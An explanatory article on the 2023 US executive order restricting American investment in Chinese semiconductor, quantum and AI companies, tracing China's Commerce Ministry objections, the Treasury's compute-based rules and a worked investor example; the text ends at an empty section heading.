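# China's Commerce Ministry and the 2023 US order restricting investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology

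## Before August 2023: US technology controls and the order on investment

On 9 August 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which directed the US Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence (AI). China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which oversees trade, foreign investment and export controls, objected the next day. It had already objected at least three times that year, when the plan had only been reported in the press, and it has responded to each later US step, most recently in October 2026.

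American officials presented the order as a narrow security rule for technologies with military uses, while China's Commerce Ministry saw it as government interference in ordinary business decisions. The American restrictions have since grown. The Treasury's regulations took effect on 2 January 2025, and Congress later put the restrictions into statute.

### What the order did

Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate international commerce after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), he declared an emergency after finding that the advance of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies was "an unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security and that certain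 American investments risked making it worse.

Biden named only the People's Republic of China, together with Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern in an annex to the order, but the president can add others later, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury explained in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023).

Biden told the Treasury to sort investments into two classes, prohibited and notifiable. US persons may not make prohibited transactions, which pose a "particularly acute" threat because they could significantly advance a country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. They may make notifiable transactions, which "may contribute" to the threat, but must report them to the Treasury. A "US person" is any American citizen or permanent resident, any company organised under US law (including its foreign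 branches), or anyone in the United States. If an investor makes a prohibited transaction after the rules take effect, the Treasury can force a sale, seek civil penalties or refer the case for criminal prosecution.

The order restricted nothing on the day it was signed, however. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *With Biden Executive Order, a U.S. Outbound Investment Control Regime* (2023), told clients that it came without "any immediate new legal obligations or restrictions". The Treasury first had to write the rules. That August it published an advance notice, which set out early ideas and questions for public comment until 28 September but did not include draft rules. The final rule followed in October 2024. The Treasury did not propose to apply the bans retroactively, but it warned that it might later ask about deals struck after 9 August 2023. An investor considering a Chinese chip company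 in autumn 2023 therefore faced no legal bar but had some reason to hesitate.

In a fact sheet, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *President Biden Issues Executive Order Addressing United States Investments* (2023), officials sketched what they had in mind for each sector:

| Sector | Possible ban | Possible duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Chip-design software; chipmaking equipment; design, manufacture and packaging of advanced chips; supercomputers | Design, manufacture and packaging of less advanced chips |
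| Quantum technology | Quantum computers and some components; certain sensors; quantum networks and communication systems | None |
| AI | A narrow set of uses, such as military surveillance, which the Treasury asked the public to help define | Software for certain uses with possible military or intelligence applications |

Some commentators called the programme a "reverse CFIUS", after the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The comparison is loose because the Treasury did not expect to review deals one by one (*President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment in National Security Technologies*, *American Journal of International Law*, 2023). Investors would have to work out for themselves whether a deal was illegal, reportable or neither.

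### The gap in the export controls

In October 2022, ten months before the order, the US Commerce Department took a much more forceful step by imposing new export controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The law firm Steptoe described the controls as an ambitious attempt to limit China's access to American innovation in the sector, and senior US officials hailed them as a paradigm shift. China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization that December. The Netherlands, home of the technology for making the most advanced chips, announced its own controls in March 2023, and Japan did so weeks later.

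Export controls govern the sale or transfer abroad of goods, software and technology. They can stop a Chinese company from buying an advanced American chip, but they do not stop an American fund from buying a stake in that company and helping it develop its own chip. For this reason, an official in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing Executive Order* (2023) described investment screening as filling "a critical gap", and the Treasury argued that such investments undermined the export controls already in force.

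The argument that there is a military threat depends on two further premises. The first is that the technologies matter to armed forces. Biden's order mentions more sophisticated weapons and breaking cryptographic codes. The second is that China's government tries to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector, so an advance at a commercial start-up may reach the army.

US officials were less worried about money than about know-how. A reporter on the White House call asked why the planned rules would exempt shares traded on a stock exchange, if the aim was to stop Americans from funding Chinese AI. "Ultimately, China doesn't need our money," an official answered, noting that the country is a net exporter of capital. By this account, China lacked know-how, which tends to come with particular kinds of investor. A venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies,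 also advises the managers, introduces them to experts and customers, helps them hire, and lends them a reputation that attracts other investors. The order lists these as "intangible benefits", and someone who buys a few shares in Shanghai doesn't provide them.

Biden wrote in the order that countries of concern "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" American investment, a claim that would be true even if none had yet done so, and he cited no cases. In February 2024, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which the House set up to examine competition with the party, documented cases involving five American venture capital firms in *The CCP's Investors* (2024). The committee found that the five had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese technology companies that it tied to the army, human rights abuses or China's chip supply chain. It also described mentoring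 and help with recruitment and expansion abroad. One of the firms, Walden International, had backed the chipmaker SMIC, and its internal memorandum listed Beijing's support for the semiconductor industry as a reason to invest.

That is decent evidence that the help existed, but weaker evidence about weapons. The committee chose firms with a large Chinese business, and more than $1 billion of the total went to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which the committee treated separately from the companies it linked to the Chinese military. Sequoia Capital, one of the firms, said in its defence that it had entered China when US policy encouraged businesses to invest there.

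### How much money was at stake

In February 2023, Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, which used data for 2015 to 2021 from Crunchbase, a commercial database of company financing. They found that 401 of the 2,299 deals in Chinese AI companies, or 17 percent, had at least one US investor, and that 167 US investors took part in total. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised over the period.

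The $40.2 billion is the full value of every funding round that an American investor joined, including money from Chinese and other investors. If an American fund contributed $5 million to a $500 million round, the total includes all $500 million. CSET stated that it did not know the American share. A later paper, *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that 243 US investors funded 474 Chinese AI companies "with $40.29 billion" between 2015 and 2023. This wording attributes the entire sum to Americans, but unless CNAS separated out their contributions, its figure may also include other investors' money.

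American investors therefore took no part in more than four-fifths of the deals, but they tended to join large rounds. They also invested early in a company's life, when advice and contacts are worth most. Of the deals that CSET observed, 91 percent were at venture capital stages. One firm, GGV Capital, took part in 43 of them, according to the South China Morning Post.

US investment in China had already shrunk by August 2023. The Wire China, citing the data company Preqin, reported that American venture capital and private equity firms raised no new China-focused funds in 2022. Carnegie China, in *How Biden's New Outbound Investment Executive Order Will Impact U.S.-China Relations* (2023), put "active" US investment in China, where the investor is involved in the business, at under $10 billion in 2022. Americans supplied about 5 percent of all foreign investment in China in 2021 and 2022.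 Carnegie China expected the order to have little effect on the Chinese economy as a whole, since Chinese households save over 40 percent of their income and domestic banks have plenty to lend, but thought that losing American expertise could slow innovation.

The case for the order therefore depends on how much that expertise was worth. *Outbound Investment Controls* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023) called how indispensable American venture capital was to Chinese firms in these sectors "the key question". CSET's deal counts show that Americans were present at the start of many Chinese AI companies, but not whether those companies would have done worse with Chinese backers alone. CSET advised Washington to proceed cautiously and collect better data before restricting anything. The duty to report notifiable transactions follows part of that advice, but the bans went further than the evidence then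 available could justify on its own. Some sceptics also argued that cutting off foreign know-how would only push China to become self-sufficient sooner.

### "De-risking" and "decoupling"

Administration officials insisted that the measure was small. They described it as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a short list of technologies, and repeated on the White House call that it was "a national security action, not an economic one". They also placed it under a policy of "de-risking", which means limiting economic ties only where they create a security risk, while "decoupling" means cutting ties between two economies in all sectors. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said in a speech on 27 April 2023 that "we are for de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling". A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Trade Representative Katherine Tai had both denied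 wanting to decouple. The European Union had also adopted de-risking. Few officials anywhere claimed decoupling as their own policy, although Berman noted in *President Biden Has Banned Some U.S. Investment in China*, an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, that some in the American debate wanted a more complete break.

The order was narrower than others in Washington wanted. Biden left out biotechnology and energy, and the Treasury planned to exempt most passive investment. Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was "appeasing industry at the cost of national security". But Biden also directed the Treasury to consider within a year of its rules taking effect whether to add technologies, and to advise him on adding sectors or countries. Two weeks before he signed the order, the Senate had voted 91 to 6 for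 a bill that would cover more sectors, as well as passive investments, but would only require reporting, not ban any investments.

The claim that security and economics were separate is harder to accept in full. An advanced chip can guide a missile or run a shopping site, so a rule that slows a Chinese chipmaker for security reasons also slows its commercial business. Steptoe's lawyers judged that US trade and investment policy was already having "a decoupling effect" and thought the order would speed it up. They cited a 24 percent fall in US imports from China in the first half of 2023. Tariffs and a shift towards suppliers nearer the US caused much of that fall, so it is weak evidence about the effect of investment rules in particular.

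### The Commerce Ministry's objections before the order

The Commerce Ministry is the part of the Chinese government with the most direct interest in foreign capital. It courts investors, and at a press briefing it presented measures, drawn up with the Ministry of Science and Technology, to encourage foreign companies to open research centres in China. It also conducts trade negotiations, speaks for China in trade disputes and imposes restrictions of its own. On 14 February 2023 it issued a notice telling officials to put national security at the centre of all export control work on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. That month it first used its "unreliable entity list", a blacklist of foreign companies, against two American firms that sold arms to Taiwan. The Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心) reported both steps in its trade newsletter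 (2023).

On 16 February, two days after the export control notice, a journalist asked the ministry's spokeswoman, Shu Jueting, about reports that Washington planned to ban some American investment in Chinese technology companies. According to *China speaks out against reports of US investment curbs* (Liu, 2023), in the state newspaper *China Daily*, she replied that using administrative means to interfere in companies' decisions undermined market rules and the international trade order. She said it would harm companies and investors and would not benefit China, the United States or the world, but she made no threat or specific demand. According to a fuller account in another state paper, Global Times' *Biden's reported plan to bar US investments in Chinese high-tech firms* (2023), she also said that China took in 1.23 trillion yuan of foreign investment in 2022, up 6.3 percent, and that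 American companies remained welcome.

Shu objected more strongly as the reports became more definite. On 27 April, the day of Sullivan's speech, she described the curbs as "typical of non-market behavior" and as discrimination against particular countries, according to Global Times' *China will firmly oppose new US policy to restrict investment in China* (2023). She said that the United States kept denying that it sought to decouple, and that she hoped its actions would match its words. On 11 May, according to a MOFCOM transcript (2023), she accused Washington of trying to coerce its allies into similar curbs and of destabilising supply chains. "If true, China will firmly oppose these practices," she said.

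These are commercial arguments about who may decide where a company invests and whether a government may single out one country. In the three replies, as the ministry and state media reported them, Shu did not address the American claim that investors' expertise was helping the Chinese military. At that stage she could respond only to leaks, and the White House had not yet set out its reasoning in full. Yellen explained the plan's aims to Chinese officials before the signing, and in July China's ambassador in Washington indicated that Beijing would retaliate if the plan went ahead.

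## 10 August 2023: what the two Chinese ministries said

Biden signed the order in the early hours of 10 August, Beijing time, and China's Commerce Ministry and Foreign Ministry had both responded by about midday. The Commerce Ministry seems to have spoken first. *China responds to US restrictions on high-tech investments toward China* (Fan, 2023) had reported its statement on the China Daily website by 8:36 a.m., while the Foreign Ministry's English text is timestamped 12:09 p.m. The two ministries used much the same language about markets and supply chains, but only the Foreign Ministry told Washington to cancel the order.

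### The Commerce Ministry's statement

The Shanghai news site Shine published the fullest English version of an unnamed Commerce Ministry spokesperson's comments, in *China's commerce ministry comments on US administrative order on outbound investment review*. The spokesperson said that by limiting its own companies' investments abroad, the United States was decoupling and severing supply chains "under the guise of de-risking", this time in investment. The spokesperson also said the order departed gravely from the principles of market economy and fair competition that the United States itself advocates, affected companies' normal business decisions, undermined the international economic and trade order, and made industrial and supply chains around the world much less secure.

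The spokesperson added that China was "seriously concerned" and reserved the right to take measures. The spokesperson ended by saying that China hoped the United States would respect market laws and fair competition, and would not obstruct trade or the recovery of the world economy.

The English translations differ in places. *China slams Biden's order limiting U.S. overseas tech investment* (2023), an Associated Press (AP) story published by Salina Post, includes the phrase "decoupling and chain-breaking". *China slams Biden order banning some US investments* (2023), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, includes "gravely concerned". None of the English versions contains a demand to cancel or withdraw the order.

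Much of the statement was three months old. On 11 May, when the plan had only been reported in the press, ministry spokeswoman Shu Jueting said such curbs ran counter to the market economy and fair competition, affected normal business decisions, undermined the economic and trade order and disrupted supply chains (Wang 2023, *China stands strong against apparent US restrictions*). In August the ministry repeated that list almost word for word and added the charge about de-risking and the reserved right to act. It had therefore settled on most of its objections before the White House published its reasons, and it did not revise them in response.

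China reserved the right to take measures but did not commit to any. NDTV's *Damages International Trade Order*, a syndicated report, noted that the spokesperson mentioned no specific countermeasures, although China's ambassador had hinted at retaliation in July. China had some means of retaliating. It had recently barred the American chipmaker Micron from selling to operators of critical infrastructure, and since 1 August it had required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. But Carnegie China thought Beijing had few ways to respond to the investment order without hurting its own economy, which was struggling with falling prices and high youth unemployment.

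### The Foreign Ministry's demand

The Foreign Ministry used harsher language. A spokesperson said that China "strongly deplores and firmly opposes" the restrictions and had made a "serious démarche", a formal diplomatic protest, according to the ministry's official English text, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on President Biden's Signing of Executive Order* (2023). Other English reports, such as *China opposes U.S. restrictions on investment in China* (2023) from the state broadcaster CGTN, translate the same remark using "strongly dissatisfied" instead.

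The spokesperson made the same complaints as the Commerce Ministry about market principles, the trading order and supply chains, and also said that national security was "a front". According to the spokesperson, the real aim was to deprive China of its right to develop and to preserve American supremacy, which was "blatant economic coercion and tech bullying". The spokesperson said Biden had committed to not seeking to decouple from China or halt its economic development, and called on the United States to honour that commitment, "immediately cancel the wrong decisions" and remove the restrictions.

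Hong Kong's government issued a statement at 9:30 that evening because the annex to Biden's order covers the city as well as the mainland. A spokesman said that the United States "should withdraw the unreasonable measure" (HKSAR Government, 2023). He cited US$64.1 billion of trade between Hong Kong and the United States in 2022 and a US$45.6 billion stock of American direct investment in the city at the end of 2021. Those totals cover every sector, so they don't measure how much trade or investment the order would affect.

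| | Commerce Ministry | Foreign Ministry | Hong Kong government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | "Seriously concerned" | "Strongly deplores and firmly opposes"; formal protest | "Strongly rejects and disapproves" |
| Alleged purpose of the order | Decoupling under the guise of de-risking | Denying China its right to develop; preserving US supremacy | None given |
| Next step | Reserves the right to take measures | Will follow developments and safeguard China's rights | Will monitor developments and safeguard Hong Kong's rights |
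| Request to Washington | Respect market rules and stop obstructing trade | Cancel the decision immediately and remove the restrictions | Withdraw the measure |

On 10 August, the Foreign Ministry and Hong Kong called on the US to revoke the order, but the Commerce Ministry did not. *China's Commerce Ministry Hopes US Won't Decouple From China* (Gao, 2023) reported that by early November the Commerce Ministry was asking for the restrictions to be cancelled.

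Neither ministry explained the difference in tone, which may reflect their different jobs. The Foreign Ministry delivers protests to other governments, while the Commerce Ministry has to keep American companies interested in China. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was also planning to visit later that month.

### How news reports merged the two statements

Many readers outside China would have missed the difference. Radio Free Asia's *China slams US tech restrictions* (2023) attributed the demand to revoke the order to "Beijing" and only then named the Foreign Ministry. Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong strongly rejects and disapproves of new US policy* (2023) reported that "Beijing" was strongly dissatisfied. AP quoted the Commerce Ministry's charge of decoupling as an accusation by "China". Newspapers commonly use this shorthand because each ministry speaks for the same government, but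 it obscures which ministry made which request.

*'Economic Coercion'*, an article by Das (2023) for the Indian outlet Firstpost, said that the Chinese government had expressed strong dissatisfaction and, in the next sentence, that it hoped the United States would respect market laws. The first remark came from the opening of the Foreign Ministry's statement and the second from the end of the Commerce Ministry's, although Das distinguished between the ministries later in the article.

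Some Chinese state media also made the response sound firmer than it was. Global Times reported a vow of countermeasures in the headline of *China decries US 'economic coercion' over investment ban, vows 'necessary' countermeasure* (2023), but quoted the Commerce Ministry only as reserving the right to take measures. Fan (2023), in *China makes démarche to US over investment curbs*, kept the two statements apart and attributed each correctly, but the subheading over the Commerce Ministry's part is "Right to take counter-measures". Readers who relied on the merged versions would think the Commerce Ministry had wanted the order cancelled from the start, and would miss that its request changed between August and November.

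### Whether a narrow measure can be decoupling

The order fell far short of decoupling in the economy-wide sense that American officials gave the word. The White House's *President Biden Signs Executive Order on Addressing United States Investments* (2023) referred to a "narrow set of technologies" and reaffirmed a "longstanding commitment to open investment". The sums involved support that description. US trade with mainland China was US$759.4 billion in 2022, according to the Hong Kong government. Active American investment there was less than $10 billion, and the order would apply to only part of it.

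The Commerce Ministry's claim is accurate only if decoupling can also happen one sector at a time, which is a reasonable way to use the word. Washington already restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so once it also bans investment, an advanced Chinese chipmaker has few American ties left. The ministry's reference to decoupling "in the investment field" fits this reading, because it presents the order as extending a decoupling already under way in other fields.

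Carnegie China considered the order narrow but thought it took de-risking "to a new level", because the United States was for the first time limiting flows of capital as well as people and products. This was not quite the first limit on capital, since in 2021 Washington moved to restrict American trading in the securities of named Chinese companies that it linked to the military. The 2023 order was new in covering whole fields of technology rather than named companies.

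The Foreign Ministry saw the order as part of a broader effort to hold China back. It accused Washington of "weaponizing tech and trade issues" and called the order a move to "phase China out". Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, told Radio Free Asia that the United States kept denying that it intended to decouple from China while repeatedly doing so. The White House also described the order as an addition to existing controls on exports and on foreign purchases of American companies.

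China had some grounds for expecting further restrictions. J. Philip Ludvigson, a lawyer and former Treasury official, told AP that the order "explicitly provides for a future broadening to other sectors". Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, called it an essential step that "cannot be the final step". But these remarks concern what Washington might do later, while the ministry accused Washington of already decoupling.

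The ministry also made a claim about motive when it used the word "guise", and it offered no evidence for that claim. Eswar Prasad, a trade economist at Cornell University, saw the order as partly an effort to protect American commercial interests, according to Das. He may well have been right, but a government can have both commercial motives and a real security concern. The planned exemption for publicly traded shares and bonds also counts against the ministry's claim. If Washington had mainly wanted to deprive China's economy of capital, it would have had little reason to leave most passive investment alone.

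### Market principles and business decisions

The charge that the United States was betraying its own principles holds only if those principles allow no security exception, or at least not this one. Washington had never claimed to follow markets without exception, and it had controlled exports and screened foreign takeovers for decades. The Commerce Ministry also accepts security exceptions, since it runs China's export controls and had told its officials in February 2023 to put national security at the centre of that work. The disagreement was therefore over whether this exception was justified, and the ministry gave no argument on that point.

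American officials responded that China had long had broad, arbitrary and opaque investment restrictions of its own, according to Carnegie China. Those restrictions weaken China's standing to complain, but they don't show that the order was consistent with American principles.

The ministry had a stronger argument about "fair competition", because the order allows an American fund to back a quantum computing start-up in Seoul but not an identical one in Shanghai. The Biden administration openly singled out China because it believed the Chinese government passes civilian technology to the army. Whether the unequal treatment is unfair depends on whether that belief is correct.

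The complaint about business decisions has the same weakness. The order is meant to affect those decisions, which is objectionable only if the government has no good reason to interfere. The American case was that investors profit from a successful Chinese chip company while other people bear the risk that its technology strengthens China's military, so investors left to themselves will give that risk too little weight. Governments restrict private arms sales on similar grounds.

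The American companies affected by the order did not react with much alarm. The US-China Business Council, on behalf of 270 American companies that do business in China, expressed appreciation in its *USCBC Statement on Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2023) for the administration's efforts "to craft a targeted action". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said in *U.S. Chamber Comments on Outbound Investment Screening Executive Order* (2023) that it would use the comment period to make sure the measure was "targeted and administrable". Both groups had been talking to the administration while it drafted the order and still hoped to influence the details, so they had reason to be polite. But their responses suggest that they thought they could work with the order.

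Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, objected more strongly. He told Global Times that the ban deprived American companies of a constitutional right to choose how to use their money and property. He cited no clause or court ruling in the article. Biden relied on emergency powers that Congress had given the president.

The China Daily article *US tech investment curbs slammed* (Fan and Zhang, 2023) set warnings from American chip companies beside the two ministries' statements. The chief executives of Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm had urged the administration in July to consider a pause before new measures, but their concern was sales. Qualcomm earned more than 60 percent of its revenue from the China region, so it had much more to lose from export controls than from a limit on buying stakes in Chinese start-ups.

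### Trade rules and supply chains

The Commerce Ministry said that Biden's order undermined the "international economic and trade order", but it named no rule that the United States had broken, and it is hard to find one. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on goods limits bans on exports as well as imports, which gave China a basis for challenging the American chip controls in December 2022, but a stake in a company is not a good. The WTO agreement on services covers some investment, such as a bank opening a branch abroad to serve customers there. However, its obligations mainly concern how a government treats foreign services and suppliers, whereas Biden's order restricts Americans.

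Investment treaties do little to help China either. China has none in force with the United States, and such treaties usually protect investors against the country that receives their money. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a code on capital movements that does cover residents' investment abroad, but China isn't a party to it and it allows exceptions for security. The WTO agreements also have security exceptions, and the United States maintains that each country may decide for itself when to use them.

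A lawyer might still build a case on the services agreement, but the ministry did not try to. Its claim makes more sense as a political argument that countries have prospered by letting capital move freely and that the largest economy was setting a bad example, whether or not its order was legal.

The claim about supply chains was the weakest of the four. The ministry made it in the present tense, but on 10 August the order did not yet restrict anything. Even once in force, it would not block shipments of chips or machinery. It could affect supply only indirectly, if Chinese companies failed to replace American money and advice and therefore built less. China's licensing rules for gallium and germanium, which had taken effect nine days earlier, applied to the materials themselves and so could disrupt production much more directly.

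Experts quoted in Chinese state media also expected little disruption. Gao Lingyun of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that the order had no extra significance or chilling effect, though he accepted that it would hinder funding for some Chinese companies. An unnamed executive at a Chinese technology company said the market had already absorbed the news. According to Reuters figures cited by Global Times, American venture capital investment in China had fallen from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, and to only $1.2 billion so far in 2023. If so little American money was still arriving, a ban on part of it could hardly disrupt the world's supply chains seriously.

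The order could have done more harm as a signal to investors. Elaine Dezenski of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told AP that an existing chill on investment "now risks turning into a deep freeze". She attributed that chill to China's own national security and anti-espionage laws, which made it harder for companies to run routine checks on their partners. Foreign direct investment in China had fallen 89 percent year on year in the second quarter of 2023, before Biden signed the order.

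### The military-use argument

The Commerce Ministry did not respond to the American claim that US investment was helping China's military. In the English versions of its statement, the word "security" appears only in connection with supply chains. The spokesperson did not deny that American investors had helped companies with military customers, or argue that Chinese investors could have provided the same help. The ministry also did not propose a narrower rule, such as a ban limited to companies with known military contracts.

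The Foreign Ministry did mention national security, accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept", a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy for using security as a reason to restrict ordinary commerce. But it did not say what national security should cover or why these technologies fall outside it, and it would have to do both to show that Washington had stretched the concept too far.

The Commerce Ministry had been more specific in 2021. When the United States added nine companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, to a list of alleged military companies, the ministry replied that these were well-known brands in home electronics, appliances and civil aircraft. This was a factual answer to the accusation that anyone could check against what the companies sold.

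The 2023 order was harder to rebut in this way because Biden named technologies instead of companies. The ministry could not point to a company's phones or airliners, and a general assurance that no Chinese chip or AI company works with the army would not have been credible. The ministry did not challenge the evidence either, although Biden cited no cases in the order and nobody had measured how much American expertise contributed to Chinese military technology.

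## August 2023 to February 2025: from assessing the order to asking for its removal

On 17 August 2023, a week after the Commerce Ministry's first statement on Biden's order, spokeswoman Shu Jueting said at the ministry's regular press briefing that the order harmed both others and the United States. The ministry had just met companies to learn how the order would affect them, was making a full assessment, and would take "necessary" measures based on the result, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2023).

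That was slightly firmer than the ministry's statement of 10 August, which had only reserved the right to act. But Shu set no date for finishing the assessment, and she does not seem to have asked Washington to withdraw the order. Neither Xinhua's report nor Zhong's China Daily article, *China* (2023), includes such a request.

Shu came closest to the American argument about know-how when she answered a different accusation, that China obtained American technology by force or through takeovers to replace American companies. She denied any forced transfer and said that acquiring technology by buying companies is normal business. She assumed that investment can carry technology across borders. US officials made the same assumption, but they worried about know-how passing from investors to the companies they invest in.

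### Gallium and germanium

At the same briefing, Shu defended China's new licensing rules for exports of gallium and germanium. She called China's controls "cautious and moderate" and said they protected national security, Zhong reported. In July she had said that they targeted no particular country and that exporters who met the rules would get permits (Zhong, 2023, *China's export control measures not a complete ban*). On 10 August, the day China protested against Biden's order, its Ministry of State Security published an article calling the controls legitimate because both metals have military and civilian uses (Yang, 2023, *Export control on rare metals 'legitimate'*).

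These controls rested on a security exception like the one behind Biden's order. But China's licensing system could still allow civilian sales and China had named no target, whereas Biden named China and planned to ban some deals outright. In the first month, however, China exported no gallium or germanium, according to Mining Weekly's *China exported no germanium, gallium in Aug after export curbs*. Unsold gallium piled up in China, where demand was also weak, and the domestic price fell 9 percent. By 21 September the Commerce Ministry had approved some licences, according to Xinhua's *China approves certain export applications for gallium, germanium* (2023).

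### The request to lift the restrictions

The Commerce Ministry's first reported request to remove the order came on 2 November 2023, five weeks after the Treasury's comment period closed. A reporter asked Shu about American banks, manufacturers and trade bodies that wanted a narrower measure. She replied that the restrictions would put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors and slow technological progress, as those businesses feared. According to Xinhua's *China says US investment restrictions are self-defeating* (2023), she hoped Washington would act on its assurances about decoupling and lift the restrictions.

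The ministry had argued mainly from market principles in August, but Shu now appealed to American self-interest and cited American companies in support. Her request was milder than the Foreign Ministry's call in August to cancel the order immediately. The Treasury had not yet published even a draft rule, so there were no restrictions in force to lift, and she was in effect asking Biden to drop a plan. He was due to meet President Xi Jinping near San Francisco two weeks later, which may explain the timing of her request.

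The ministry was also trying to win back investors. Total foreign investment in China fell 8.4 percent in the first nine months of 2023, to 920 billion yuan. At the same briefing, Shu promised to shorten the list of industries where foreign ownership is limited and to lift such limits in manufacturing, Gao reported.

The Treasury published its draft rule on Friday 21 June 2024, and the Commerce Ministry responded the following Monday. According to China Daily, the ministry repeated its request to lift the restrictions and again reserved the right to act. It also called the draft a typical "generalization of the national security concept". The Foreign Ministry had made that complaint in August 2023, but the Commerce Ministry had left it out at the time.

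The ministry added that the draft contradicted the "important consensus" that Xi and Biden had reached in San Francisco. The two governments published separate accounts of that meeting, and in the American one Biden said he would keep acting to stop advanced American technology from being used against the United States, without unduly limiting trade and investment. Biden had not promised to give up such restrictions, though Chinese officials could fairly argue that the draft limited investment too much.

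### The Treasury's tests for AI companies

The Treasury issued the final rule on 28 October 2024 and applied it to deals completed from 2 January 2025. The rule's categories for chips and quantum technology were close to those officials had outlined in August 2023. For AI, the Treasury combined tests of a system's purpose with tests of how much computing was used to train it.

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on a large body of data. This takes a vast number of operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The Treasury counts these operations. The table draws on *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a guide by the law firm Pillsbury, and the Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)*.

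| Test | Investment banned | Investment reportable, if not banned |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | System designed only for such a use, or developer intends such a use | System designed for such a use among others |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | No ban on this ground | Developer intends such a use |
| Training computation, any data | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^23 operations |
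| Training computation, mainly biological sequence data such as DNA | More than 10^24 operations | More than 10^23 operations |

Meeting any one test is enough. An investor can estimate the computation needed to train a typical language model by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 50 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 3×10^24 operations. The same formula gives about 3.3×10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, using the developer's figures and counting only the parameters active for each token.

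### An American fund and a Chinese start-up

Suppose that in March 2025 an American venture capital fund pays $20 million for a stake in a private company in Hangzhou that has trained a general-purpose chatbot using 3×10^24 operations. The fund is a US person, the company is Chinese, and the Treasury's rules cover share purchases. Training the chatbot took 30 times as much computation as the reporting threshold, but less than a third of the amount that triggers the ban. The fund may buy the stake without asking permission, but must report it to the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

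The deal becomes illegal if the company trained the model mainly on DNA sequences, because the limit is then 10^24 operations. It is also illegal if the company intends the chatbot for military use, however little computation training it took.

The fund has to find these things out for itself, because the Treasury publishes no list of these companies. The Treasury expects investors to question the company, seek written assurances and check public records, and it may treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A fund that doesn't ask can be held liable as if it had known what it would have learned. The maximum civil penalty is $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, so the fund in this example could face a penalty of $40 million. For wilful violations, the maximum criminal penalty is a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

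If the company later trains a successor with 2×10^25 operations, the fund can keep its shares, since the Treasury does not require investors to monitor a company after a deal. The fund cannot join the next private funding round, but if the company then lists on a stock exchange, the fund can buy more shares there, provided it gains no more than the usual rights of a small shareholder.

### Whether most of the affected industries lack a security link

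The ministry responded to the final rule on 30 October 2024. According to Xinhua's *China strongly opposes U.S. rule on investment restrictions against China*, it said that most industries related to chips, AI and quantum computing had no connection to national security, but that the ban would affect them all. *China against latest US' restrictive investment measures* (Wang, 2024) has "the vast majority" instead of "most". This was the ministry's first direct challenge to the security argument, more than a year after Biden signed the order. The ministry also asked Washington to define the boundaries of national security properly, but did not suggest where they should lie.

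The ban does not affect all these industries, contrary to the claim. An American may invest, without filing a report, in a Chinese company that uses AI to sort parcels, if the company trained its system with fewer than 10^23 operations and does not intend it for any of the listed uses. Americans may also invest in companies that make ordinary chips, but they must report those investments.

The ministry's claim that many of the companies are civilian is better supported. A company that trains a film-making model with 2×10^25 operations falls under the ban, however its customers use the model. Investments in Chinese chip design, manufacture and packaging are all at least reportable, even when the chips are for washing machines. Paul, Weiss also noted that an investment is covered if the company does any listed work, even if the money is for something else. The computation tests are a proxy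 for military value, and they will cover more civilian companies as training runs grow.

In the final rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury justified this breadth with the argument behind the order, that Beijing seeks to compel private companies to share their technology with the military and security services. On that reasoning, even a film-making company with no military contacts has a security link.

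To refute this, the ministry would have had to show that Beijing does not or cannot make such demands, or that large civilian models have little military value. Saying that most of the industry is civilian shows neither. That argument also conflicts with the ministry's own practice, since China requires licences for gallium and germanium because of what the metals could be used for, even when the buyer makes solar panels. The ministry would have done better to argue that the American thresholds were too low, but it did not discuss them.

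### Objections from American business

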